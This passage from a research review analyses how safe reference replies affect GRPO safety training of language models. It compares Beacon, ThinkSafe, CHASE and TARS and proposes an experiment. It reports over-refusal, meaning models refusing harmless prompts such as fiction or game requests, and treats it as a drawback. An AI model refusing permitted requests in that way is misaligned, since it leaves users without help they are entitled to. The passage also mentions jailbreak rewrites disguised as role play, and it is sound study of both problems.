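| GDPO | 16.10% | 20.9% |
| MDP-GRPO | 16.54% | 21.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 12.49% | 16.1% |
| ThinkSafe (SFT on self-written safe replies) | 4.50% | 5.6% |
| Beacon | 1.88% | 2.1% |

None of the three changes to the advantages improved on GRPO. The results for NGRPO and MDP-GRPO, which can penalize a group of violations, fit the earlier calculation.

This is only modest evidence that a target is necessary. The other methods were built for mathematics, instructions and combinations of rewards, and might do better at safety training with different settings. More importantly, Beacon without its references also gives the model no safe reply, and its error was only 4.68%, so the lack of a target can't fully explain why the other methods did so badly.

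The result for SFT followed by GRPO is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not say which data the SFT stage used. SFT on the ThinkSafe replies alone gave an error of 4.50%. If the SFT stage used the same replies, GRPO apparently undid much of their benefit. If it used other data, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A weak SFT baseline may make the newer method look better than it is, as in the mathematics comparisons that Limozin and colleagues corrected.

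A smaller experiment provides separate evidence for giving the model a target. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with each method. GRPO reduced its safety error from 48.2% to 37.0%, while SFT on self-written replies reduced it to 29.7%. SFT took about three hours, including data generation, and GRPO took 21 hours.

They also tried a method in which the model writes a response and a frozen copy of the model, given the refusal instruction, supplies target probabilities for every token. This method needs neither a successful rollout nor a fixed reference text, and it reduced the error to 28.9%. But it took 37 hours, so on this model it had little advantage over SFT, which was much faster.

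Beacon's error on Qwen3-8B was similarly low whether judged by Llama-Guard-3 (1.88%), GPT-6 (2.10%) or human annotators (1.94%). This agreement matters because Llama-Guard-3 had also filtered the references. Four automated methods for finding prompts that break a model's safety training had an average attack success rate of 1.33% against Beacon, compared with 11.75% against GRPO.

The improvement was less uniform on other models. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, Beacon's safety error was 16.26%, compared with 24.69% for GRPO. But on HarmBench, one of the three sets of harmful prompts, the two models gave harmful responses at almost the same rate, 30.90% and 31.89%. On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Beacon's HarmBench rate was slightly worse than GRPO's (20.93% compared with 18.77%). A safe reference for every harmful training prompt evidently doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on new ones.

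### What the references contributed

Besides using references, Beacon filters the model's responses. It ranks the eight responses by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. It keeps the three pairs with the largest gaps and drops the middle two responses. The full system also uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts and adds a KL penalty on the harmless ones.

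| Version of Beacon | Safety error | Safe rollouts on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 5.16% | 24.3% |
| Filtering and references | 2.36% | 49.7% |
| Full system without references | 4.68% | 50.4% |
| Full system without filtering | 5.42% | 50.5% |
| Full system | 1.88% | 50.6% |

The large apparent benefit from references in the first two rows, a drop in error from 5.16% to 2.36%, is unreliable because these errors do not fit the definition used in the main results, an average of four rates. In the second row, the model refused 14.40% of harmless prompts, which alone would add 3.6 points to that average, more than the reported 2.36%. The full system's error of 1.88% does match the four-rate average exactly. Either the second row uses a different average or one of its figures is wrong.

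A more useful comparison is to remove the references from the full system, which raises the error from 1.88% to 4.68%. The references therefore cut the error by about 60%, but this 2.80-point reduction is only about a fifth of Beacon's 13.64-point lead over GRPO. The share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts hardly changes, at 50.4% without references and 50.6% with them.

Most of the lead over GRPO therefore comes from other sources. Filtering alone probably doesn't explain it, because the two responses it drops usually have the smallest advantages and would have contributed little. In a group with identical rewards, dropping them does not restore a signal.

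Graded rewards may explain more. The preliminary GRPO runs scored responses as either safe or unsafe, whereas Beacon uses continuous scores from a reward model. Eight violations will rarely get the same continuous score, and standardization turns even small differences into large advantages. If four violations score 0.101 and the other four 0.099, their advantages are about +1 and −1. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues call this low-variance amplification and consider it a fault because the small differences may be noise.

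With an informative reward model, however, the same amplification could help. If the slightly better violations contain a warning or a partial refusal, making them more likely could lead the model to sample a full refusal, even without a reference. The ablation can't confirm this because it doesn't test graded rewards separately. It also has no run that adds references to plain GRPO.

The one-fifth estimate applies only to adding references to a system that already works fairly well. SFT on the same replies reached 4.50% with no reinforcement learning, and Beacon reached 4.68% with no references. Each alone removes most of the starting model's error, so their benefits overlap, and the share of the improvement credited to references depends on which component is added first.

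An average error also gives little information about prompts on which the model always violates. The share of all-unsafe groups during training is more informative. Chen and colleagues tracked this share on Qwen3-8B as they added filtering, then references, then the remaining components. It generally fell with each addition, as did the semantic entropy of the unsafe responses. This is their most direct evidence that references help when whole groups fail. But they did not follow a fixed set of initially unsolved prompts, so the fall may come partly from prompts that already produced an occasional safe response.

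### Refusals for disguised requests

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite harmful requests, for example as fiction or role play, until Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them. They then used GRPO to train Llama on about 800 of these successful rewrites and about 800 plain harmful requests, which it already refused.

A response that complied scored 0, and a refusal scored at least 0.55, or more if it was well reasoned. When all six responses to a rewrite complied, the group gave no signal, which Markasserithodi and colleagues call GRPO's variance problem. Even so, the share of rewrites that Llama refused rose from 0% to 48%.

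The starting figure of 0% partly reflects selection, because they kept only rewrites that the model had complied with. Suppose the model refuses a rewrite 10% of the time. It would comply in nine of ten single tests, but 47% of groups of six responses would contain a refusal. Training on the plain requests may also have made the model more likely to refuse the rewrites. The rise to 48% therefore doesn't show that GRPO can correct a model that truly never refuses.

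For the second stage, they sampled more responses from the partly trained model at a high temperature and kept the best refusal for each rewrite. Another language model wrote a refusal only when the model produced none. They then used SFT to train the model on these refusals, refusals of plain requests, and ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

They tested the trained model against five kinds of attack not used in training. Their main measure, the StrongREJECT score, runs from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more convincing and specific harmful answers. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. After two more rounds of training the attacker and the defender, it fell to 0.115, a total reduction of 76.0%.

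The improvement varied widely between attacks. On the JailbreakBench requests, the refusal rate under AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts automatically, rose from 38% to 79% after the first round. Under PAIR, which revises its prompts in response to refusals, the rate stayed at 11%. When the researchers trained the defender on PAIR's prompts instead, its harmfulness scores under PAIR fell by between 72% and 87%, but the average reduction over all five attacks was only 28.6%. Training on refusals mostly protects against requests like those it includes, so the range of prompts that have references matters as well as the references themselves.

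Markasserithodi and colleagues do not report how many rewrites needed a refusal from the other model, or how often the final model refused the training rewrites. They also give no attack results for the model after GRPO alone. The final results show that the whole procedure works, but not how much the inserted refusals helped on prompts the model had never refused.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have added safe references to groups in which every response from a language model is a violation and measured the effect of those references separately.

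*SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) adds a safe and an unsafe example trajectory to those a driving model samples, but it computes the reward mean and standard deviation from the sampled trajectories only. If those all have the same reward, they still get no penalty, whatever the examples score. In *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), a model that reads images and text reflects on each unsafe response and writes a correction. The correction replaces the unsafe response in the group, so the method doesn't directly compare the two.

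A decisive experiment would separate the target from the penalty. Four versions of GRPO would be enough for the main comparison:

| Version | Penalty on all-violation groups | Safe text to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | No | No |
| GRPO with an imaginary success | Yes | No |
| GRPO with a log-likelihood term outside the group | No | Yes |
| GRPO with the reference inside the group | Yes | Yes |

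The training prompts should be harmful requests on which the model produced no safe reply in two separate sets of, say, 512 attempts. The second set removes many of the prompts on which the model was merely unlucky in the first. Rewards should be pass-or-fail, since graded scores can produce a signal without a reference. The entropy bonus should be zero or very small.

The two versions with safe text should use the same references, equally often and with equally strong imitation. Both should add a reference only when every rollout fails and should use plain log-likelihood, so that they differ only in the penalty. A fifth run could use the policy shaping of Yan and colleagues to test whether its small weights on unlikely tokens slow the learning of a refusal's first words. A sixth should train on the references with SFT first, then use ordinary GRPO.

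The main measure would be the share of safe replies to the selected prompts when the model is given no instruction to refuse. Testing it on similar harmful requests held out of training would show whether it had learned more than the references themselves, and testing it on harmless requests would show whether it had started refusing too much. Each version needs several runs, and the judge should not be the model that supplied the reward.

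The earlier calculations predict that the imaginary success will help little and that the two versions with safe text will perform about equally. If inserting the reference into the group worked clearly better than keeping it outside, the penalties would have a larger effect than the single-prompt calculation predicts, perhaps because learning carries over between prompts. If neither version beat SFT followed by GRPO, there would be little reason to mix references into reinforcement learning on these prompts.

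## What side effects do inserted refusals have?

A safe reference for a harmful prompt is usually a refusal, and a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may start refusing harmless ones too. When Chen and colleagues added references to a partial version of Beacon, refusals of harmless test prompts rose from 10.2% to 14.4%. They fell to 1.2% once training also rewarded helpful answers to harmless prompts and kept the model close to its original behaviour on them. Over-refusal also occurs in training without references, so the main remedies change how training treats harmless prompts. Another side effect, a loss of reasoning ability, seems to depend more on who wrote the reference.

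### Where refusing should stop

Log-likelihood training makes every token of the reference more likely. If all the references open with the same apology, give no reasons and stop after two sentences, the model learns those traits along with the refusal. A harmful prompt also doesn't show which of its features justify refusing. The model could learn to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm, requests that contain the word "kill", or all requests.

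For example, suppose three features add to the log-odds of a refusal. Every prompt has the first, every prompt that sounds harmful has the second, and only truly harmful prompts have the third. The model starts out refusing every prompt 0.1% of the time, and training raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 95%. Harmful prompts have all three features, so each feature gets the same gradient and contributes a third of the increase in log-odds. The lower two rows assume that training also keeps the refusal rate on some harmless prompts at 0.1%.

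| Prompts used in training | Refusals, plain harmless prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts that sound harmful | Refusals, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 2.6% | 42% | 95% |
| Harmful and plain harmless | 0.1% | 12% | 95% |
| All three kinds | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95% |

A language model has far more features than this, but the same problem arises whenever harmful prompts share features with harmless ones. Adding ordinary requests to the training data keeps the model from refusing ordinary requests, but only partly protects harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the refusals, so a model that samples its own refusals can also learn to refuse harmless prompts.

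### Over-refusal with and without references

The usual test is XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. The table shows the share of these prompts that each of four models refused. DirectRefusal is SFT on existing refusals, each preceded by the same line of thought. ThinkSafe is SFT on replies the model wrote itself.

| Model | Before training | DirectRefusal | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
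|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 32.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 37.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2% | 43.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% | 50.0% | 25.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, DirectRefusal cut harmful responses by only 5 to 7 points on three sets of harmful prompts but raised refusals of safe prompts by 31 points. Lee and colleagues found that smaller Qwen3 models refused safe prompts even more often after the same training, with the rate reaching 83.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. Size alone doesn't explain these high rates, because the smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 8.4% of the safe prompts.

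GRPO used no reference answers, yet it brought the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 25.6%. Refusing is an easy way to earn a safety reward, and once the model samples a refusal, GRPO can make refusals more common. ThinkSafe and Beacon train on safe replies to harmful prompts but still have low rates. They also train on harmless prompts, which probably explains much of the difference from DirectRefusal.

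The form of a refusal can affect unrelated abilities. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but left it in the answers to harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B then scored 64.1% on mathematics and science questions instead of 67.6%, and its safety error rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the safety error fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, but reasoning accuracy also fell, from 44.0% to 42.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between responses with and without reasoning disrupts how the model normally reasons, though they did not test this directly.

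### Separate rewards for harmless prompts

Beacon limits over-refusal by using different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts and adding an extra KL penalty on the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each technique on Qwen3-8B.

| Version of Beacon | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Filtering only | 10.2% |
| Filtering and references | 14.4% |
| Full system without separate rewards | 7.8% |
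| Full system without the additional KL penalty | 6.6% |
| Full system without references | 1.6% |
| Full system | 1.2% |

The rise from 10.2% to 14.4% is about ten more refusals among 250 prompts, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Most of the 14.4% was already present with filtering alone, which gave a rate five times the 2.0% that the same model reached with ordinary GRPO. The paper does not explain this difference. In the full system, removing the references changed the number of refusals only from three to four. The references therefore apparently cause no measurable over-refusal on this test when the harmless-prompt side of training is under control.

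The separate rewards use a reward model's scores for safety, utility and honesty. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score. On a harmless prompt, it is the smaller of the safety score and the average of all three scores. Suppose a refusal of a harmless request scores 0.95 for safety, 0.10 for utility and 0.80 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.90 on each. The refusal would get the higher reward if only safety counted. Under the rule for harmless prompts, the refusal gets 0.62 and the helpful answer gets 0.90, so GRPO makes the helpful answer more likely.

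This correction works only when a group contains both refusals and helpful answers. If the model refuses a harmless request in all eight rollouts, the group has no helpful answer to reinforce, which is the original problem in reverse. The KL penalty can still help because it doesn't depend on differences in reward. The starting model is a good target for harmless requests, unlike for problems the model has never solved, since Qwen3-8B refused only 0.4% of the safe XSTest prompts before training.

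Chen and colleagues say this anchoring applies only to harmless prompts, so that it doesn't restrict safety updates. But their basic GRPO objective already includes a KL penalty with a weight of 1 on every prompt. The additional term therefore strengthens the anchor on harmless prompts, while the basic penalty still applies to harmful ones.

A similar anchor works in SFT. In a variant of ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues replaced the usual loss on harmless answers with a KL penalty that compares the model's full next-token distribution with the original model's. The full distribution contains more information about the original model's behaviour than one sampled answer. On Qwen3-0.6B, the change reduced the safety error from 29.7% to 26.4% and raised reasoning accuracy from 44.0% to 45.5%.

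### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The training procedure in *CHASE* shows how easily a test on ordinary requests can miss over-refusal. Markasserithodi and colleagues left harmless prompts out of the GRPO stage because they expected almost no gradient from prompts the model already handled well. They also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small set of trainable ones, and argued that the frozen weights would preserve helpfulness. Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that, because the added weights affect the model's output on every prompt.

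The SFT data also included harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset, paired with helpful answers. The paper gives the share of harmless examples as a third in one place and a half in another. The final model refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts but complied with only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

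| Type of safe prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts such as games and stories | 8% |

The pattern matches the three-feature example. The harmful requests in training were often disguised as fiction or role play, and Alpaca's ordinary requests did little to teach the model to separate fiction from harm. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the refusals by arguing that most real attempts to get round a model's safety training use some form of pretending. The errors are understandable for that reason, but they are still a serious drawback for someone who wants help with a novel or a game.

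Training on the look-alikes is a more direct remedy. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) introduces TARS, a recipe that applies GRPO to a mixture of harmful, plain harmless and ambiguous prompts. The ambiguous ones come from OR-Bench, a set of harmful requests that language models rewrote as harmless ones that still sound toxic. TARS rewards answers to harmful prompts based on a moderation score, and answers to all the harmless prompts, including the ambiguous ones, for completing the task.

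When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts with a safety reward, the reward quickly levelled off, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too. They then varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model safer under attack but increased refusals and shortened its reasoning. Adding the ambiguous prompts from OR-Bench reduced refusals at a similar level of safety, most clearly when at least half the prompts were harmful. They measured refusals on XSTest, whose prompts differ from OR-Bench's, so the reduction did not come only from training on the test prompts.

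Applying the general task reward to the harmful prompts gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusals, but over a narrower range. Separate rewards let a trainer choose a safer model that refuses more often or a less safe one that refuses less often. The experiments used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and inserted no references during reinforcement learning, so they don't show how many ambiguous prompts would offset a given number of references.

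Results from the first stage of TARS suggest that references for harmful prompts don't have to make a model refuse more. Before reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues lightly fine-tuned the model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. This considerably reduced refusals on XSTest and made the model slightly safer. Some of the answers were refusals, but others taught the model a safe alternative to refusing by responding to the user's situation. For example, when asked how to beat up a stronger person, DeepSeek-R1 discussed how to face such a conflict.

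### Refusals in the model's own words

The replies a model writes under ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse are more predictable to that model than a larger teacher's replies, but that alone doesn't show that they make better training data. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two similarly sized models, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, on each other's safe replies.

Training Qwen on DeepSeek's replies cut its reasoning accuracy by 22.6 points, whereas training it on Qwen's own replies cut accuracy by half a point. Training DeepSeek on Qwen's replies also damaged its reasoning, but reduced its safety error by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own replies. The damage occurred even though the two models were similar in size, and larger teachers from the same family did not consistently do better than the model itself.

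The instruction to refuse also biases the replies a model writes itself. Suppose 40% of a model's safe replies to a harmful prompt are flat refusals and 60% offer a safe alternative. If the instruction raises the share of flat refusals to 95%, the model will learn that mixture, even though it wrote every reply itself. The new mixture's KL divergence from the original is 0.70. Lee and colleagues prove that their targets stay closer to the original model than a teacher's do as long as the teacher's excess divergence exceeds this shift. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the teacher's excess divergences on the two kinds would have to add up to more than 0.70 to meet this condition.

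This theorem concerns closeness to the original model and does not predict over-refusal. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on STAR-1, a dataset of safe reasoning from a larger teacher model, led to an over-refusal rate of 12.0% on XSTest, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe. But using a larger teacher's data doesn't by itself explain over-refusal, because SafeChain's data also come from a larger teacher and it too scored 1.6%, though with a much higher rate of harmful responses.

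Experiments on preference training are another reason for caution about outside text. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected one. In one version, the model wrote several responses and a reward model chose the best and the worst. In others, the preferred response came from GPT-4o or another stronger model, and the rejected one from the model itself.

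The pairs from a single model gave the lowest rate of successful attacks, and preferred responses taken directly from a stronger model generally gave the highest. All the versions scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and common sense. With GPT-4o's responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could easily separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences in style instead of safety.

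An all-failure group with a teacher's reference has the same weakness. The teacher wrote the only success and the model wrote every failure, so style predicts the reward perfectly. GRPO has some protection that DPO on fixed pairs lacks, because the model keeps writing new responses, and any that copy the teacher's style but still violate the rule score as failures. The comparison with DPO is also limited because Wang and colleagues tested resistance to attacks and did not measure over-refusal, and because their best method requires the model to write at least one better response, which a model that always violates the rule cannot do without help.

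### When safe and unsafe replies share their wording

Training can also make the preferred safe reply less likely. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts with this kind of method, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such prompts, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

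In Razin and colleagues' simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often makes "Yes" much more likely. To see why, suppose the model places words on one scale from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. A small step in the positive direction lowers the score of "Never" by two units and that of "No" by one, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by one. Razin and colleagues show more generally that displacement is strongest when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly.

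The danger is smaller for inserted references in one respect, because a refusal usually differs greatly from a violation. A log-likelihood term also raises the reference's probability directly, but Razin and colleagues found that such a term prevented the damage less effectively than removing the most similar pairs from the data. Their model already refused most unsafe prompts before training, so its refusal rate had room to fall.

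An inserted reference could still have less effect if violations open with the same words, since some models apologize and then comply anyway. In a group with seven violations and one reference, the reference has an advantage of 0.875 and each violation has −0.125, before any division by the standard deviation. If four violations share the reference's opening words, the net weight on those words drops to 0.375. If all seven do, the net weight is zero, and training can distinguish the responses only by the words that follow. Keeping the reference outside the group, as Beacon does, avoids this cancellation when all the rewards are equal, because the violations then receive no penalty.

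### Starting from a harmful beginning

A trainer can also get both refusals and violations in a group without inserting a complete refusal. *From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes Causal GRPO for models that refuse a plainly stated harmful request but continue a response that has already begun to comply. The method gives the model the harmful beginning of a response and has it write several continuations. Some continue the violation and others refuse, so GRPO can compare them using refusals the model wrote itself.

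The reward combines a general quality score with a penalty from a separate classifier, which evaluates the model's internal state after each token. The penalty grows for as long as that state resembles the harmful request, so an early refusal receives a smaller penalty than a late one. A short violation also receives a smaller penalty than a long one, which encourages shorter responses. The quality score is included partly to keep empty answers from getting a high reward.

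Zhou and colleagues report that, in most of their comparisons, attacks succeeded less often against their method than against earlier defences. Scores on mathematics, coding and truthfulness changed little, and none fell by more than 1.6 points. Their main experiments do not test whether the models refuse harmless requests more often.

The method suits models that already tend to refuse. The models in these experiments had safety training, so ordinary groups on plain harmful requests would often contain only refusals, and a harmful beginning adds violations to those groups. If a model never refuses, a harmful beginning would make refusal even less likely, and every continuation might then fail. That model needs help toward refusing, such as a safe beginning or an instruction to refuse.
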